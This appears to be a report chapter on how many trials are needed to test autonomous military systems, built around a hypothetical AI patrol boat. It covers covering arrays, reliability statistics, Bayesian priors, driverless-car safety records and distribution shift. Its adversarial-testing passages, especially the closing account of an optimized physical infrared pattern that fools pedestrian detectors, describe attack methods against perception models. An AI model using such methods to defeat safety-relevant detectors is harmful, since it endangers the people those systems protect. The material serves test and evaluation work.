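The smallest possible number of trials is mostly unknown. According to NIST, the US standards institute, mathematicians have a general answer only for pairs of two-level factors. In other cases they can narrow the range. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) shows that seven four-level factors need exactly 21 trials to cover the pairs. Ten factors need at least as many, so the minimum for the patrol boat is between 21 and 24. Covering triples takes at least 4 × 21 = 84 trials, because the trials at each of one factor's four levels must cover all the pairs among the other nine factors.

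Testers used to look up such sizes in tables that Charles Colbourn maintained at Arizona State University. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) reports that the tables were discontinued in 2025 after Colbourn retired, though copies remain online. The tables listed the sizes but not the arrays, and Grömping has been writing software that constructs many of the arrays.

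This greatly reduces the testing needed. A test bench that runs 70 encounters a day could cover every pair in about a morning, every triple in two days and every set of four in about a week. Live runs are slower, but six days on the range would be enough to cover every pair.

Some combinations are impossible. For example, an operator can't steer the boat by remote control after the radio link is lost. Testers have to exclude such pairs when they construct the array. If they deleted a trial afterwards because it contained an impossible pair, they might lose the only trial that covers several other pairs.

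Testers can also use the idea to check data they already have. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the number of different combinations in a dataset divided by the number possible. If the boat's test pictures contain 600 of the 720 pairs, their pair coverage is 83 percent. A related measure compares the test data with the training data:

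share of new combinations = combinations in the test data but not in the training data ÷ combinations in the test data.

If 60 of the test's 600 pairs never occur in the training data, the score is 10 percent. A score of zero would mean that every pair in the test also occurs in the training data, so the test could be too easy even if the two datasets share no pictures.

### Do faults in learned software involve only a few factors?

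Covering the pairs or triples is worthwhile only if most faults involve no more than two or three factors. There is good reason to believe this of conventional software. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier research that attributes most failures to interactions between only a few parameters. This fits how programmers write code, since a typical fault sits in a branch that runs when two or three conditions hold, such as "radio lost" and "returning to port". Any trial that includes those conditions will reach the fault.

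A learned detector has no such branches, and the ten factors are only the testers' description of the scene. "Low sun, rough sea, skiff" fits countless different images, and the detector may find the skiff in some and miss it in others. A trial that covers this combination tests only one example of it. The fault may also depend on a factor nobody listed, such as the color of the hull against a particular stretch of shore.

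*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, November 2026) measured how much this matters by giving four image-and-text models 1,500 questions about ordinary photographs. Wan and Wang degraded the photographs in five ways, such as blur and heavy compression, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had 400 combinations of one image fault and one text fault. They ran them all, collecting about 2.6 million responses, so they could check exactly what a smaller set of tests would have missed.

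The study looked at questions that a model answered correctly both in clean form and with each fault on its own. Two versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 29 and 26 percent of these questions wrong under at least one combination of faults, but failed fewer than 0.6 percent of the individual combination tests. An average score across those tests would therefore have made the models look almost perfect.

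The researchers then compared several ways of choosing 25 of the combinations for each question. These are the shares of vulnerable questions that each method found:

| How testers choose the 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering every pair of settings | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest faults first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

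Covering the pairs was better than choosing at random, but it missed nearly half the vulnerable questions. Testing the most severe faults first beat all 64 of the covering arrays the researchers tried, so the result was not due to an unlucky array. A covering array tests mild faults as much as severe ones, although severe ones cause more failures.

Testing only the worst conditions also missed failures. Of the questions that each of the two Qwen models passed under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, one model failed 14 percent and the other 11 percent under at least one milder combination. In one case, slight blur and a few misread letters changed a correct answer of "Black" to "Brown", although the model had passed every maximum-strength test of that question. Milder typing errors can fall on different letters, so a severe test doesn't cover the milder ones.

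These were fairly small models answering everyday questions, so the percentages won't carry over to a military detector. But the experiment shows that a learned model can pass a complete set of pairs and still have many failures left. Wan and Wang also repeated the tests to check that the failures weren't flukes. About 90 percent of the failures occurred again, and under 1 percent of a matched set of passes turned into failures.

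The most successful method used the failures of earlier models to predict where a new model would fail, so it would suit a navy that buys a series of similar boats. It predicted well even on images that had not been used to work out the testing order. But the earlier models must first be tested thoroughly. In this experiment that took 327,000 to 420,000 queries, which is practical in simulation but far too many for trials at sea.

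### Coverage of what, exactly?

A program can report high coverage and still have tested mostly the wrong situations. One reason is that coverage usually measures whether the tests reached each part of a range, not whether they reached it as often as real use would.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center examined both properties, which they call completeness and representativeness, for aircraft software that uses neural networks to avoid collisions (*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to demonstrate both but hasn't set numerical thresholds.

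The team divided the range of each input, such as the difference in altitude between two aircraft, into up to 100 bins. It then checked how many bins contained any data from earlier simulations. The result was between 64 and 100 percent for the eight inputs. To check representativeness, it compared the share of data in each bin with the share expected in use, by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

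*D* = Σ *P* × ln(*P* ÷ *Q*),

where *P* is the expected share for a bin, *Q* is the share in the data, and Σ means adding up over all the bins. The divergence is zero when the shares match. Suppose that half the boat's patrols will take place at night, but only a tenth of its tests do. Then

*D* = 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 0.51.

Stefani and colleagues suggest, as engineering guidance, counting a divergence of 0.5 or more as a failure. The boat's tests would fail, even though they cover both day and night. Four of the eight aircraft inputs also failed. One was the difference in altitude, which had a divergence of 1.04. It had data in 90 percent of its bins, but nearly all the data came from aircraft within 500 feet of each other's altitude, while the range extended to 2,800 feet either way.

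This example shows that a figure such as "90 percent coverage" means little without the distribution behind it. It doesn't show that the collision software is poor, because the simulations were designed for another purpose and the expected shares were largely assumptions. A different statistic rated the altitude data "good".

Completeness and representativeness also conflict. Attacks are so rare that testers must stage far more of them than the boat will ever meet, then adjust for how often attacks really occur when they estimate how often the boat will fail in service.

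The list of factors can itself be incomplete, in which case a high score against it is of little use. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on AI route planners, describes a way to check for gaps that comes from research on automated driving. It measures how much of the permitted operating conditions the recorded driving covers, and how much of the recorded driving fits the testers' catalog of scenarios. The navy could check its own list by filming the harbor for a month and counting the events that fit none of its categories, such as one boat towing another or a regatta crossing the channel.

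Some researchers instead look inside the network, for example by measuring neuron coverage, the share of its artificial neurons that at least one test has activated. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, dates the first such criterion to 2017 and describes many successors, including versions for language models and for reinforcement learning. This approach is attractive because nobody has to draw up a list of factors. But Wan and Wang cite a later evaluation that found raising neuron coverage doesn't reliably uncover more faults. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also objects that criteria combining network structure with combinatorial methods ignore the statistical nature of a learned model's answers.

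### Designed experiments

A covering array is good for finding out whether a combination of settings causes trouble. A designed experiment measures how much each factor matters. Suppose testers record the average distance, in kilometers, at which the boat detects a skiff:

| | Calm sea | Rough sea |
|---|---|---|
| High sun | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Low sun | 1.8 | 0.6 |

A tester who started with high sun and a calm sea and changed one condition at a time would find that low sun shortens the detection distance by 0.6 kilometers and a rough sea shortens it by 0.4. Adding the losses would predict a distance of 1.4 kilometers when both occur, but the actual distance is 0.6. Statisticians call this an interaction, and testers need to vary the factors together to find it.

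Such designs are also efficient, because every run provides information about every factor. In a balanced set of 40 runs, 20 have low sun and 20 have high sun, and the same 40 runs divide evenly between calm and rough seas. If interactions are small, twelve runs are enough to estimate the separate effects of ten two-level factors. Testers can use a small design to find the factors that matter, then use the remaining runs to study those. The Department of Defense recommends this sequential approach, and its regulations require programs to use scientific test design methods of this kind.

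The main limitation is that the analysis relies on a statistical model to estimate results for conditions between those tested. The model works well if detection distance falls steadily as the waves get higher. It can be badly wrong if the detector works in one-meter and two-meter waves but fails at one and a half because of some pattern in its training data. The method also assumes that testers can set the factors, but they often have to test in whatever weather occurs. They then cannot separate the weather's effect from that of anything else that changed the same day.

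### Searching for the edge of good performance

Testers learn most from runs whose outcome is uncertain, and automated boundary search finds the conditions where this is the case. The software starts with simulations spread across the range of conditions, finds where the results change most sharply, runs more simulations there, and repeats.

Suppose, for example, that the boat always detects a skiff close by, never detects one at four kilometers, and switches from success to failure at a single distance in between. The search software can test at two kilometers, then at one or three depending on the result, and keep halving the interval. Eight runs locate the edge to within about 16 meters. Testing at evenly spaced distances would take roughly 250 runs for the same precision. With ten factors, the edge is a complicated surface and the software needs statistical methods to locate it, but the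 principle is the same.

The whole method depends on the simulation. Live runs near the predicted edge test the simulation strictly, because a small error in the model will change the outcome there.

A learned detector might have several boundaries between success and failure, or small pockets of failure surrounded by success. If none of the initial runs falls into a pocket, the results show no change that would lead the software to test there. It may then map one boundary in great detail while missing another completely.

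### Random scenarios

Testers can also have a computer choose the scenarios at random. The guidebook calls this automatic domain randomization, after a technique for training machine-learning models. Algorithms vary both the surroundings, such as light and terrain, and the system's own condition, such as sensor noise. Random selection produces odd combinations that a planner might never think of, and it can vary wave height continuously instead of using four levels.

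Random sampling is a poor way to choose a small number of trials. On average, 24 random trials of the boat would miss about 153 of the 720 pairs of settings, all of which a covering array of 24 trials would include. Random sampling works much better with many trials. A million random simulations would include any given combination of five settings about a thousand times. Even so, they would leave about 39 percent of the 1,048,576 full combinations untested, because many draws repeat earlier ones.

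Someone still has to choose the ranges and probabilities. If the software draws wave heights only up to two meters, more runs won't show how the system performs in three-meter waves. If it picks light and time of day independently, it will waste runs on combinations such as bright sunshine at midnight.

Scoring is another problem, since nobody can watch a million encounters. Testers need some way to determine the right answer, a difficulty known in software testing as the oracle problem. The patrol boat's simulator records where every vessel is, so it can flag any run in which the boat comes within 100 meters of a ferry. Testers of a planning agent have no such reference, but they can sometimes check for consistency. For example, they can reword a report without changing its meaning and see whether the agent's plan changes, though an agent that gives the same bad plan both times would pass.

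### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing deliberately searches for failures. In automated tests, testers define a score, such as the smallest distance between the boat and a ferry during an encounter. A search program then changes the ferry's speed, the moment it turns and the angle of the sun, keeps the changes that reduce the distance, and continues until the boat breaks its 100-meter limit or time runs out. People can do something similar on the water by playing an enemy trying to win. People are slower than the program, but they may invent tactics that it was not built to try.

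This is the best way to test a system against an opponent who adapts, and random tests are a poor substitute. An enemy who knows that the detector struggles with jet skis in low sun will send jet skis in low sun every time, even if that combination is rare in ordinary harbor traffic.

Finding a failure proves that it can happen but doesn't show how often it will happen in service, and finding none may mean only that the search was weak. The Department of Defense cautions that the assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. It also warns that repeated adversarial scenarios wear out equipment, so a program may need extra systems for testing. An automated search can also return unrealistic cases, such as a ferry that turns faster than any real ship could, and engineers may waste time if they fix those first.

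Failure path testing applies a similar approach to the boat's own faults. Testers cut the radio link, fill the computer's memory or feed the software invalid sensor readings, then check whether the boat recovers or at least stops safely. According to the guidebook, mapping every path to failure is impractical in a complex system, and some failures don't show up immediately under test conditions.

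### Permitting fewer conditions

The remaining option is to narrow the conditions under which the system may operate, which engineers call its operational design domain. The navy could restrict the boat to two of the four places, two kinds of light, two kinds of weather and the two calmer sea states. This would reduce the number of full combinations from 1,048,576 to 65,536. Running them all live would still take 18 years at ten a day.

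The restriction saves few trials in combinatorial testing. Six factors still have four levels, and covering their pairs takes at least 19 trials, compared with 24 before. The main benefit is that testers can drop the conditions in which the boat performs worst or in which their evidence is weakest, and use the same 40 live runs to test the remaining conditions much more thoroughly.

The navy controls only some of the factors. It can keep the boat in port when fog is forecast, but it can't limit the number of attackers or stop them from hiding behind a ferry. Fog may also arrive during a patrol. The boat then needs a reliable way to detect that it has left its permitted conditions, and a safe response such as returning to port or handing control to the operator. A runtime monitor could detect the change and trigger the response, provided testers have checked that it measures visibility correctly.

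Each restriction also makes the patrol boat less useful, and in war the enemy may learn the restrictions. If the enemy knows the boat never goes out in fog, it would probably attack the harbor on a foggy morning.

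## How many trials does it take to show that failures are rare?

Suppose the patrol boat finishes all 40 of its live runs without coming within 100 meters of a ferry or other bystander. That would not show that the boat rarely breaks the limit, because a boat that broke it in one encounter out of 20 would still have a 13 percent chance of 40 clean runs.

If a run fails with probability *p*, and the runs don't affect each other, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* need enough runs that a boat failing at that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

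(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is close to 3 ÷ *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Days at sea, at four runs a day | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 8 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 75 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 749 | 4,742 |

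For the last column, testers add the chance of exactly one failure, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none, and again require the total to be at most 5 percent. By the same 5 percent standard, the navy's 40 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent.

"95 percent confidence" here means that a boat failing at the stated rate would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 percent chance the boat is good enough.

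Good boats can also fail the test. A boat that breaks the limit once in 200 encounters fails half as often as a requirement of 1 in 100 allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Planning for 473 runs and allowing one failure gives good boats a better chance of passing. A boat that fails once in 1,000 encounters would pass the longer test 92 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the shorter one.

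### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. In practice failures often cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how a vehicle can enter conditions that its software handles badly and stay in them for a while, or how one error can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more errors. The boat's four runs in a day also share the same weather and target crews. In the extreme case where all the runs in a day succeed or fail together, 40 runs over ten days count as only ten, and a clean record rules out only failure rates above 26 percent.

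In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao warn that ignoring even slight correlation between test results can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims about reliability. They accept independence as a reasonable assumption when demands on the system are rare and everything effectively resets between them. Testers can arrange a reset more easily on a bench than at sea. Salako and Zhao also find that a record with no failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few. One way to understand this is that a system whose failures come in long clusters could show no failures because no cluster has started yet, while a few scattered failures are evidence against clustering.

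The runs must also be a random sample of the situations the boat will meet in service. The methods in the last section choose cases deliberately, so the share of failures in a covering array is not an estimate of the failure rate on patrol. Testers can correct for this if they know how common each situation will be, but nobody knows that for a future war, in which the enemy will look for the boat's weaknesses.

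Finally, the formula applies only to a system that doesn't change. If engineers update the software after run 200, those runs tested the earlier version, so strictly the count restarts at zero, even if the update only repairs a fault. A navy that updates its boat every month could never complete 299 runs on one version at four runs a day. Software that keeps learning in service is even harder to test, and the Department of Defense guidebook describes test results for it as only a "snapshot".

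Engineers can instead plot the failure rate of successive versions and extend the trend. The guidebook suggests using these growth curves to predict when a system will be good enough, but cautions that most of the models don't account for changes in the environment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) adds that reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next. It concludes that a growth curve can't support a safety claim by itself, and that each new version of a driverless car's software needs some road testing.

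### Aircraft computers and driverless cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applied this kind of arithmetic to software such as aircraft controls. One example was a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

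Butler and Finelli also showed that growth curves don't solve the problem. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They extended the trend and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. But each successive fault causes failures less often, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

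Software that makes few decisions takes less time to test. If a program acts once a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A planning agent might act that rarely, but it takes longer than a tenth of a second to write a plan, and someone has to judge whether the plan is any good.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, examined how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to cover without a death. The report's other calculations allow for some deaths.

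| What testers want to show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20 percent, if it is similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20 percent below the human rate, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 500 years |

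Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the first calculation gives only 3.9 million miles for injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths and injuries, developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars.

### A safety record built in service

The driverless taxi company Waymo had covered about 271 million miles in five American cities without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's first figure, but Waymo drove those miles while running a taxi service, not in testing before release. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. In the more serious category, it had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Showing a difference that large takes far fewer miles than showing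 the 20 percent improvement in RAND's example.

Evidence on common kinds of crash came first. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues needed only 7.1 million miles of data to find that automated vehicles had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. With 56.7 million miles, they could compare eleven types of crash. Deaths are still difficult to assess because, at the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would involve only about three.

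An average can also hide differences between places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that the cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but more in one of them, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Developers also typically update the software as driverless cars accumulate miles, so a total like Waymo's covers more than one version.

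Militaries can build only part of such a record in peacetime. A taxi does its real job every day. The patrol boat can accumulate thousands of hours of steering around ferries, which would be good evidence about collisions, but it will hardly ever meet an attacker. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that planners have no "historic autonomy battles" to learn from and that representative data on combat against foreign forces are hard to obtain. Navies also lack a good human benchmark. The insurance institute could compare Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving, but no navy has nearly as much data on how its crews handle attacks.

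### People can take part in only a few trials

Adding an operator who can stop the boat should make failures rarer but also harder to count. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, note that AI testing typically relies on massive numbers of runs, while most programs can recruit tens of participants at best. Testers can't replace the participants with a computer model either, because nobody has a validated one.

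Having the same people repeat the test helps less than it seems to. Suppose 30 operators each work through 100 encounters, for a total of 3,000. Some operators are quicker or more trusting than others, so results from the same person tend to be alike. If those results have a correlation of *ρ*, the session is worth

3,000 ÷ (1 + 99*ρ)

independent encounters. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 3,000 encounters to about 500.

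Testing the software alone can also favor the wrong product. Helmer and colleagues give the example of software that is right 95 percent of the time but makes mistakes that people struggle to correct. It may be less reliable in practice than software that is right 90 percent of the time but works better with its operators. Suppose operators correct 20 percent of the first program's mistakes and 70 percent of the second's. Together with its operators, the first program then succeeds 96 percent of the time and the second 97 percent. Testers would need about 4,200 independent encounters with each program to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with 95 percent confidence. At 15 encounters a day, one crew would take about 280 days per program.

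Testers need far fewer trials if they test the software and the operators separately. To show directly that the team breaks the 100-meter limit in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, they need 2,995 clean encounters. If they instead run the software alone 299 times without an error, they show that it errs less than once in 100 encounters. They then stage 29 errors, each with a different operator. If every operator stops the boat in time, this shows that operators miss fewer than one error in ten. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 1,000 after 328 trials, although the confidence that both limits hold may be as low as 90 percent.

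This shortcut assumes that the staged errors are as hard to notice as real ones and that operators are no more alert than they would be on a real watch. It also leaves out failures that operators cause by overriding a correct decision. According to Helmer and colleagues, many systems depend on people to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check effectively whether people do so.

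### Counting earlier evidence

The basic formula doesn't include what testers already knew about the boat. A Bayesian analysis starts from a stated degree of belief, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends such methods. But when failures are rare, a small difference in the prior can greatly change the conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask assessors mainly for one number, *θ*, their confidence before testing that the failure rate is no higher than a strict goal, *ε*. The analysis then uses the least favorable prior that fits this statement. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p* is at least

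*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the navy requires the boat to fail in no more than 1 encounter in 100, and its developers aimed for 1 in 10,000. An assessor who is 90 percent confident before testing that they succeeded needs 76 runs without a failure to become 95 percent confident that the boat meets the navy's requirement. An assessor who starts out 50 percent confident needs 296, about the same as with the basic formula, and one who starts out 10 percent confident needs 517. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate that prior confidence of 90 percent reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million, while prior confidence of 10 percent raises them to 476 million.

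The reduction in trials is justified only if the prior is. Before sea trials, 90 percent confidence that a system meets a goal a hundred times stricter than the requirement is a strong belief, and a contractor's assurances wouldn't justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as a runtime monitor, that engineers can verify by conventional means, and from the later record of similar systems.

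The method also requires a lot of testing if a failure occurs. Suppose one person dies during testing and the developer wants to show a rate of about four deaths per billion miles. Starting from a 90 percent prior, the developer would need 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.2 billion for an analysis that began by treating every failure rate as equally likely.

Bayesian analysis also offers an alternative to restarting the count after every update. Suppose a car's old software has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles. One who is only 80 percent confident needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor had strong grounds to think the old version met the strict goal but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. For the patrol boat, after 76 clean runs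 of the old version, the same formula gives 20 more runs at 99 percent confidence and 192 at 80 percent.

### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

Testers can also reduce the number of trials by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose that in one encounter out of 1,000 a ferry turns across the boat's path in low sun, and that the boat breaks its limit in half of those encounters and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 1 in 2,000. Among 10,000 ordinary simulations, testers would expect five failures, too few for a good estimate. If they make half of the simulations turning-ferry cases instead, they would expect 2,500 failures. Each failure then counts for only 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, the real frequency of the case divided by its frequency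 in the simulations. The estimate is

2,500 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005,

which is again 1 in 2,000. The typical error is now under 2 percent of that value, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary simulations.

The method assumes that testers know which cases are dangerous and how often they occur in practice, and that the simulated boat fails when the real one would.

Simulation can still measure a high failure rate quickly. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated drives to test the route-planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. It estimated one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. But the simulator gave the software the exact position of every object, so the estimate excludes errors in interpreting camera images.

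### Stopping early

In a sequential design, testers examine the results after every run and stop once the evidence is strong enough either way, so they don't have to fix the number of runs in advance. The mathematician Abraham Wald worked out the standard rule for when to stop for the American military during the Second World War.

Suppose the navy wants to accept a boat that fails once in 1,000 runs and reject one that fails once in 100, with at most about a 5 percent chance of error in each case. A test of fixed length takes 628 runs and allows two failures. Under Wald's rule, each clean run counts slightly in the boat's favor and each failure counts heavily against it. The navy accepts the boat if the first 326 runs are clean. One failure postpones acceptance to run 581, and the navy rejects the boat if a second failure occurs within the first 185 runs. The rule rejects bad boats quickly,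 since a boat that fails in a tenth of its runs will have its second failure after 20 runs, on average.

The navy must choose the stopping rule beforehand and keep to it. Suppose it plans 299 runs without a failure, sees one failure, and then decides to continue to 473 runs, the number required when one failure is allowed. A boat that fails once in 100 runs on average would pass this test 7.6 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent. The boat also has to stay the same until the test ends. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because the engineers will want to fix the fault as soon as they see the first failure.

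## Does a test result hold for another place, enemy or software version?

The failure rates in the last section apply to one version of the patrol boat in one set of conditions. Suppose the navy tests the boat in its home harbor in June. In November it sends the boat abroad with updated software, to guard a port against an enemy who has watched it for a month. The navy may still learn something from the June tests, but how much depends on what has changed and how the boat's software reacts.

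### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift means that the data a system meets in use differ from the data in its training or tests. If *x* is a picture and *y* is its correct label, the probability of meeting the two together is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of shift by which probability changes. Applied to the harbor, three of them look like this:

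| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*), the mix of pictures | The light is weaker in winter |
| Label shift | P(*y*), how common each kind of vessel is | Armed boats become rarer |
| Concept shift | P(*y* given *x*), the correct label for a given picture | The enemy starts to arm ordinary fishing boats |

Testers can often correct an old result for a change in the mix. Suppose the detector misses 10 percent of armed boats by day and 40 percent at night, and nine-tenths of the tests took place by day. The overall miss rate in the tests is

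0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 percent.

If half the patrols abroad are at night, testers can expect a 25 percent miss rate without running another trial. Label shift is similar, and it explains the earlier fall in the detector's precision on patrols where armed boats were rare.

The correction needs a measured miss rate for every condition. If nobody tested the boat in fog, the formula can't be applied to a foggy port. Reweighting also doesn't help with concept shift, where the correct label for the same picture changes. A detector that labels every fishing boat harmless was right in June but is wrong about identical pictures in November.

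### A new environment

A learned detector uses whatever separates the categories in its training pictures, which may not be the object itself. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this with synthetic aperture radar, which images the ground by day or night and in any weather. The images came from ATRNet-STAR, a collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. China's National University of Defense Technology built it, according to *SAR-GTR* (2025).

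Shaya trained a network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on almost 78,000 images from a factory, a city and woodland. Shaya then repeated the experiment with the vehicle blanked out of every image, and again with everything blanked out except a square around the vehicle.

| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
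| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Random guessing would score 2.5 percent. In familiar scenes, the network could identify the vehicle from the background alone three times out of four, presumably because each type had stood in a different place. In new scenes the background was misleading, and hiding it raised accuracy by eight percentage points, but only to 30.8 percent. The background therefore accounts for a small part of the drop in accuracy between familiar and new scenes. The 96.8 percent is probably too high, because the held-out images came from the same scenes as the training images, and Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates.

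The older American benchmark, MSTAR, has the same weakness. When the middle of each image was blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground, a network still picked the right vehicle out of ten military types 73 percent of the time. A score of 99 percent on the full images therefore doesn't show that a network recognizes the vehicles. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer collection, also found that methods that did well on earlier data could not cope with new scenes and viewing angles.

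Shaya also measured how quickly accuracy fell as the test images moved further from the training data. The networks were trained on radar images taken at some downward angles and tested on images taken at others. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Training on more angles didn't help when the total number of images stayed the same, because it left fewer images at the angle nearest the test angle.

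Small changes in distance can matter as much. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, trained a detector on US Army infrared images of four vehicles at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometers. They scored it by mean average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall across alarm thresholds. The detector scored 99.6 percent on other images from those distances but 37.7 percent at 3 kilometers, where its score was 62 percent for a T-72 tank and 16 percent for a pickup truck. At longer range a vehicle covers fewer pixels and its surroundings look different. The 99.6 percent also overstates the detector's performance, because the training and test images for a given distance came from the same short videos. The Army filmed each vehicle at each distance for only a minute by day and a minute by night.

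Some results do carry over. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained detectors on one collection of infrared drone images and tested them on others. One detector did nearly as well on a different collection. Others, trained on grayscale images, scored below 0.095 out of 1 on a collection called LRDDv3, which is hard even for a detector trained on it (0.418). But detectors trained on LRDDv3 did much better on other collections than detectors trained on those collections did on LRDDv3, so a result may carry over from one place to another but not in the opposite direction.

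According to *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report to the US Air Force, existing theory cannot reliably predict how well a learned model will perform in a new environment. Testers therefore have to measure the model's performance there, or somewhere very similar.

Developers can also adapt the detector to the new place. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four car detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them in Utah, where they scored between 53 and 63 percent. The team, which included Army Research Laboratory scientists, then used generative AI to produce labeled training images that resembled Utah, and the scores rose to between 69 and 75 percent. This method required real photographs of Utah, labeled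 only by whether each contained a car. A military may have few such photographs of a place it can't fly over, and the adapted detector is a new version that it has to test.

### An enemy who adapts

An enemy changes the mix of situations on purpose, like the one in the earlier example who sends only jet skis in low sun. Suppose the boat always misses attackers in that combination and never misses any others. The combination is one of 16 pairings of light and target type, so the boat would miss about 6 percent of attackers in a balanced test but all of the attackers this enemy sends. Reweighting would give the right miss rate only if the testers knew in advance what the enemy would choose.

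The enemy can also change what the detector sees. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) optimized a physical pattern against each infrared pedestrian detector using one set of images, then tested it on other sets without further adjustment. The attack succeeded 17.5 percent of the time for one combination of detector and images and 95.8 percent for another. It was least effective on the images with the most varied weather, so an attacker's test results don't fully carry over to new conditions either. The tests used recorded images, and the success rate could differ outdoors against a moving camera. The detectors' performance on ordinary images would not have shown where the attack would work well and where it would work poorly.

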